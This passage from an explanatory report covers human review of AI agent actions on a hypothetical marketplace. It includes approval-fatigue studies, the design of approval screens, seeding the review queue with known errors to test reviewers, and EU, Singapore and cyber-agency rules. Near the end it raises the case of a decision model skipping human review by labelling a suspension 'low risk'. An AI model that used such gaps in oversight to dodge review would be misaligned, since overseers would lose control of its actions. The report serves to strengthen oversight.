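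| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approves safe actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so its choice of which actions to send didn't cause the lower figure in the second row. Asking people in that group less often didn't by itself make them more careful. They had more time for each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, and still approved slightly more of the unrequested actions.

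Standing rules did worst, 20.1 percentage points behind approving every action after statistical adjustment. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Eighteen actions are also too few to test for the fatigue that builds up over a working day.

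Neither the simulation nor the experiment tests what the marketplace needs, which is trained staff reviewing a few difficult cases every day for months. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Giving reviewers time to look at more evidence is a better reason for requiring fewer approvals than increasing review time from 8 seconds to 12.

### What a reviewer needs

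Hossain and colleagues tested how much the information on an approval screen matters. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four screens and asked them to judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
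| The original request and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the auditor's file, the last screen showed that the agent was about to send an attachment containing data from the raw invoice rows. It also showed the user's original restriction alongside, but the reviewer had to decide whether the two conflicted.

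Most of the improvement came from adding information to the screen. The gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than a real queue would. Even with the best screen, people still approved about one unsafe request in four.

A reviewer deciding on one of the marketplace's suspensions should have:

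- **The original request.** The buyer's own words might show that they wanted a replacement lamp and never alleged fraud.
- **The evidence.** The screen shows the courier's record, the seller's reply and who supplied each fact. It also marks anything the chain couldn't establish.
- **The consequence.** "This will stop about $600 of sales a day and affect 14 open orders" is more useful than "Approve action?"
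- **Enough time.** A target of 30 cases an hour would cancel the 20 minutes allowed for each suspension.
- **The power to refuse.** The reviewer can reject the suspension, choose a milder restriction or stop the chain if several cases look wrong.

Refusing must also be as easy as approving. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that reviewers will refuse less often if approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation and a manager's signature. The marketplace could require a short reason for either decision. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need authority to withdraw an agent's access and reverse its pending actions, because otherwise they can approve an agent's work but cannot intervene in it.

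### Testing the reviewers

The marketplace can test its reviewers as Anthropic tested its coders, by inserting cases with known answers into the queue. For example, it could take an old case in which the seller did nothing wrong, attach a proposed suspension, and disconnect the suspension program for that case. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which cases are tests.

Some of the test cases inserted into the review queue need to be ones that reviewers should approve. Otherwise, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The errors in the other cases should come from real failures where possible, because artificial ones may be easier to spot. Reid and colleagues suggest giving people plenty of time to judge old cases, then comparing their answers with what reviewers catch under the normal workload.

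Suppose the marketplace inserts six errors a day, about 2% of the 288 cases. If reviewers catch 90 of the 120 errors inserted over 20 days, their catch rate is 75%, give or take about 8 percentage points. One reviewer with 30 results would have a margin of about 15 points, so 20 days is enough to judge the team but not to rank its members.

No single measure is enough to show that reviewers have stopped paying attention. In this invented example, two teams have the same results in January:

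| Measure | Both teams in January | Team A in June | Team B in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per case | 4 min 50 s | 2 min 10 s | 2 min 10 s |
| Refusal rate | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Inserted errors caught | 76% | 41% | 77% |

Both teams became faster and refused fewer cases. Team B probably did so because its reviewers gained experience and the chain improved. Team A now misses most inserted errors, so it is probably faster because its reviewers approve cases out of routine. Review times and refusal rates are still useful early warnings, because the marketplace gets them every day without inserting errors.

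If the catch rate falls, the marketplace should reduce the workload before blaming the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of cases per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They also suggest reserving some cases for people to decide from the start, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to disagree with the chain's decisions.

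### What the rules require

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

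Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It applies only to high-risk systems, and much of what payment and moderation chains do isn't on the Act's list:

| Use | Is it on the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Refunds and ordinary payments | Generally no |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | The credit entry specifically excludes it |
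| Removing posts or listings | Generally no |
| Suspending a customer's account | Generally no |
| Ending a working relationship, such as a driver's contract with a platform | Probably yes |

A seller's account is harder to classify. The employment entry covers decisions to end "work-related contractual relationships", and the Act's introduction extends this to people who provide services through platforms. The text leaves room for a seller of handmade lamps to argue that the shop is their work, and for the marketplace to reply that it provides a place to sell goods and doesn't manage the seller's labour.

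The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The rights to human review under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR already apply.

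#### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. In this guidance, which is not law, the regulator IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA also asks them to audit human oversight regularly, and the inserted errors would help the marketplace do that.

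The government announcement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI) gives payments as an example of an action that creates new risks. It describes automation bias as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past. By that account, the marketplace's reviewers could become less careful as its chain of AI calls improves.

#### Guidance from cyber agencies

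Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these alternatives may carry less risk.

According to CyberScoop, the guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions, and that system designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. In the marketplace, the decision model therefore shouldn't be able to skip the reviewer by labeling a suspension "low risk". The code that receives the suspension request should send it to a person regardless of the model's label.
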